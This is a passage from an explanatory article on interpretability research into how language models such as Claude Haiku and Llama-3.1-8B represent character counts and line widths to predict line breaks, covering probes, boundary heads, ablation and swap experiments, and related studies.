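$$s(d)=\frac13\left[\cos\frac{2\pi d}{150}+\cos\frac{2\pi d}{75}+\cos\frac{2\pi d}{50}\right].$$

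| Difference between the counts | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 75 | −1 | −0.33 |

With three circles, similarity falls faster near the correct count, but then it drops below zero, recovers and drops again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and found it in Haiku, where counts far apart can have a slightly positive similarity. They show that when vectors are similar only to their neighbours, compressing them into a few dimensions as faithfully as possible produces ringing. For counts on a ring, the best compression keeps only the lowest-frequency waves. Haiku's curve is close to this ideal, since such waves explain at most 10 per cent less of its variation than the same number of principal components.

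The early count is still imprecise. Probes trained to predict the exact count after the second layer are typically off by 5 characters, but the word in the example overshoots the line by only 2. Over the next two layers, the similarity between the representations of different counts falls more steeply as the counts get further apart, which should make them easier to separate.

### Comparing the count with the line width

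At each line-break token, the model represents the length of the line that just ended, using a separate curve from the one for the current character count. To estimate the remaining space, the model has to compare this length with the current count, and certain attention heads do this as part of computing where to attend. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier position, then attends most to the positions whose keys point in the same direction as the query.

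In the residual stream, the vectors for a character count and an equal line width point in only loosely similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights rotate the count and width curves into near-perfect alignment, but with an offset, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost as long as the previous one. On the three circles above, rotations of 14.4, 28.8 and 43.2 degrees move every count forward by 6, so 44 lands on 50, or 94 on 100 in text with wider lines.

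This comparison wouldn't work if the numbers were represented along a straight line. In one dimension, the match between query and key is the product of the two numbers, so a count of 44 gives 2,200 with a width of 50 and 4,400 with a width of 100. The product keeps growing with the width instead of peaking where the two are close.

A single boundary head cannot distinguish every amount of remaining space, because its output rises over some ranges and falls over others. One head in Haiku, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. A second head's output varies most between 10 and 20 characters remaining, and a third's between 5 and 15. Together, the heads' outputs trace a curve in two dimensions, with a different point for each amount of remaining space.

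### Break or no break

Whether the next word fits depends on both the remaining space $r$ and the word's length $\ell$. Near the end of the network, Haiku represents these two quantities in almost perpendicular subspaces, where both curves are only slightly bent. The line has to break whenever $\ell-r$ is greater than zero, so a flat boundary separates breaking the line from continuing it. In the example, $\ell-r$ is 8−6=2, so the line breaks. A word of 5 characters would give −1 and fit on the line.

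On real text, the boundary fitted to the average activations had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it scores a position where the line should break higher than one where it shouldn't 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors arise because the boundary was fitted using the word that actually came next, whereas Haiku has to predict it. The score shows that the two kinds of position are easy to separate, but no intervention tested whether Haiku uses this boundary. In the graph for one prompt, the most influential feature becomes active when the next word would overrun the line, and its two strongest inputs were features for the coming word and the approaching end of the line. That fits the account, although the graph describes a replacement model rather than Haiku itself.

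### Changing the count and distracting the heads

The causal evidence is stronger for the character count. When Gurnee and colleagues set the count subspace to zero in one early layer, prediction errors rose sharply where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. They compared this intervention with removing a random subspace of the same size.

They also replaced one count with another. In their main example, the line has a width of 50 and ends, so far, in "also called", after 42 characters. The completion "aluminum." needs ten more, so Haiku breaks the line. They moved the activation $h$ from the average for 42 characters, $\mu_{42}$, to the average for another count $c$, but only within the six-dimensional subspace whose directions are the columns of $P$:

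$$h'=h+PP^{\top}(\mu_c-\mu_{42}).$$

The intervention covered three neighbouring early layers and the last two tokens, with the count at "also" kept 6 characters lower. With a count of 40 or less, the word would fit. Changing these six dimensions was enough to switch Haiku between breaking the line and continuing it. Swapping values in the two-dimensional subspace for the remaining space also changed the prediction. The paper gives the sizes of these effects only in plots.

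This is close to an interchange intervention, since the hypothesis predicts which counts should cause a break. However, lines with more characters usually have more tokens too, so the average for a count of 30 also reflects fewer tokens. Swapping counts between lines with the same number of tokens but different numbers of characters would separate the effects of characters and tokens. The heads' corrections for long and short tokens suggest that characters matter, but the evidence for these corrections comes from analyzing weights and attention patterns.

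Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but they also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, which drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Haiku originally gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs reduced this only moderately, and the break usually remained the top prediction, but a few pairs, mostly ones common in code or used as separators, reduced it substantially. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. This correlation is weaker evidence than the swap because an inserted string can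 affect the model in other ways, but the researchers predicted the effect of "@@" from what they knew about the heads.

### The same curve in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the swaps in Haiku, whose weights are not public. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in open models at the company T-Tech. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, trained probes on every layer, and fitted a rotation to the first two principal components:

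| Model | Best layer | $R^2$ of the probe | Variation in three components | Characters per full turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% | 155 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% | 154 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% | 155 |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% | – |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% | 177 |

Most of the models have a smooth, ordered curve, though it usually needs three dimensions rather than six and is clearest in later layers than Haiku's. Llama and Gemma-2 also have features that are each most active at a particular point in the line, such as a Llama feature that peaks near 62 characters.

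The T-Tech study suggests that training text matters more than size in how well a model predicts line breaks. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 19.7 per cent of them right, while the smaller Pythia-410M got 63.8 per cent. Probe results are also an unreliable guide to how well a model predicts the breaks. Gemma-3 models predicted 64 to 75 per cent of them, yet the probe for the 4-billion-parameter version did worse than the one for Pythia-410M.

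All of this evidence comes from probes, principal components and sparse autoencoders, without any intervention, and Sinii and Balagansky call the probing correlational. The agreement on a turn of about 155 characters may also reflect the line width chosen for the experiment. When only nearby counts are similar, the largest components tend to be the slowest waves that fit the data, and here the data cover 150 characters. Wrapping the same documents at 80 characters would show whether the turn shrinks with the line width.

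### Removing the count from Llama-3.1-8B

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added the missing intervention for one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how many characters too early it breaks a line. At layer 5, three principal components accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variation between the average activations for different character counts. Setting those three directions to zero raised the average error at a line width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. Replacing the values with their average gave very similar results, so the larger error doesn't come from zero being an unusual value.

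This shows that Llama depends on the information in these directions, but not that it depends on the helical shape. Three further results suggest that the shape is only part of the explanation.

Todd and colleagues tested a slightly different subspace by training three probes to read the count directly, as a position on a line and on a circle of period 155. Removing the probes' directions had little effect at line widths up to 150, but the error grew in wider lines. Later layers evidently don't rely most on the directions that best reveal the count to a probe.

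In a second experiment, they trained small additions to the model's early layers to move its activations towards a perfect helix. This training did not reward correct line breaks, but the average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks brought it down to 4.6. Training the activations towards evenly spaced points on a straight line gave an error of 8.4, so the improvement did not require a helix.

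Finally, Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates back into the original model. This reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the benefit must come from changes outside the three dimensions that the training targeted. The experiment in Haiku swapped one count for another and checked where the model then broke the line, but Todd and colleagues did not do this in the original model.

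### Countdowns to other targets

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a similar comparison in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it to write sentences with a set number of words, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grows as the sentence approaches that length. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end, as Haiku's boundary heads do.

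The model can also infer a target length from examples. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, each between backticks, and the beginning of a third. They replaced the activations at the closing backticks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, almost as accurately as when it was given the other prompt.

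The patch shows that the closing mark stores a length the model uses, just as a line break in Haiku stores the width. The patch replaces whole activations, so it doesn't test their geometry. Cosine similarities and principal components provide the evidence that lengths and positions lie on matching curves, with the same ripples as in Haiku.

### A count and an operand

The count curve resembles the helix that models use for operands. Both combine a component that grows with the number and components that rotate, and a linear probe reads the number well from either, even though neither is a straight line. Both can also be rotated to change the number they represent. Rotating the count curve moves 44 to 50 so that a head can compare it with the width, and the Clock algorithm would also reach 50 by rotating the circles for 44 by the angles for 6.

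The count curve does not repeat as the circles for arithmetic do. In Llama-3.1-8B, those circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so 44 and 54 share a point on each of them. The count curve makes a single turn over 155 characters, which places 44 and 54 about 23 degrees apart. The 155 is the extent of that one bend, not a period. When Todd and colleagues extended the counts to 300, the curve did not make a second turn in the same three dimensions, and the share of variation that the ideal helix captured fell from 69 to 18 per cent.

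This difference suits the two tasks. A sum must have the right last digit. For a line break, an error of 1 matters less than an error of 10, and the model never writes the count, so it does not need to divide it into decimal digits.

An operand's value also belongs to a single token, so the 44 in "44+6=" has the same value wherever it falls on a line, whereas the character count depends on the position in the line and changes with each new token. When 44 appears in a wrapped paragraph, it adds only two characters to the count, and the same vector may have to hold both the count and the value 44. None of these studies patched a character count into a sum, which would show whether the model can use it in arithmetic.

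Tracking position in a line does not give a model a general ability to count. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven open models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Without written reasoning, the models did about as well as guessing, and their answers depended mostly on the last few letters.
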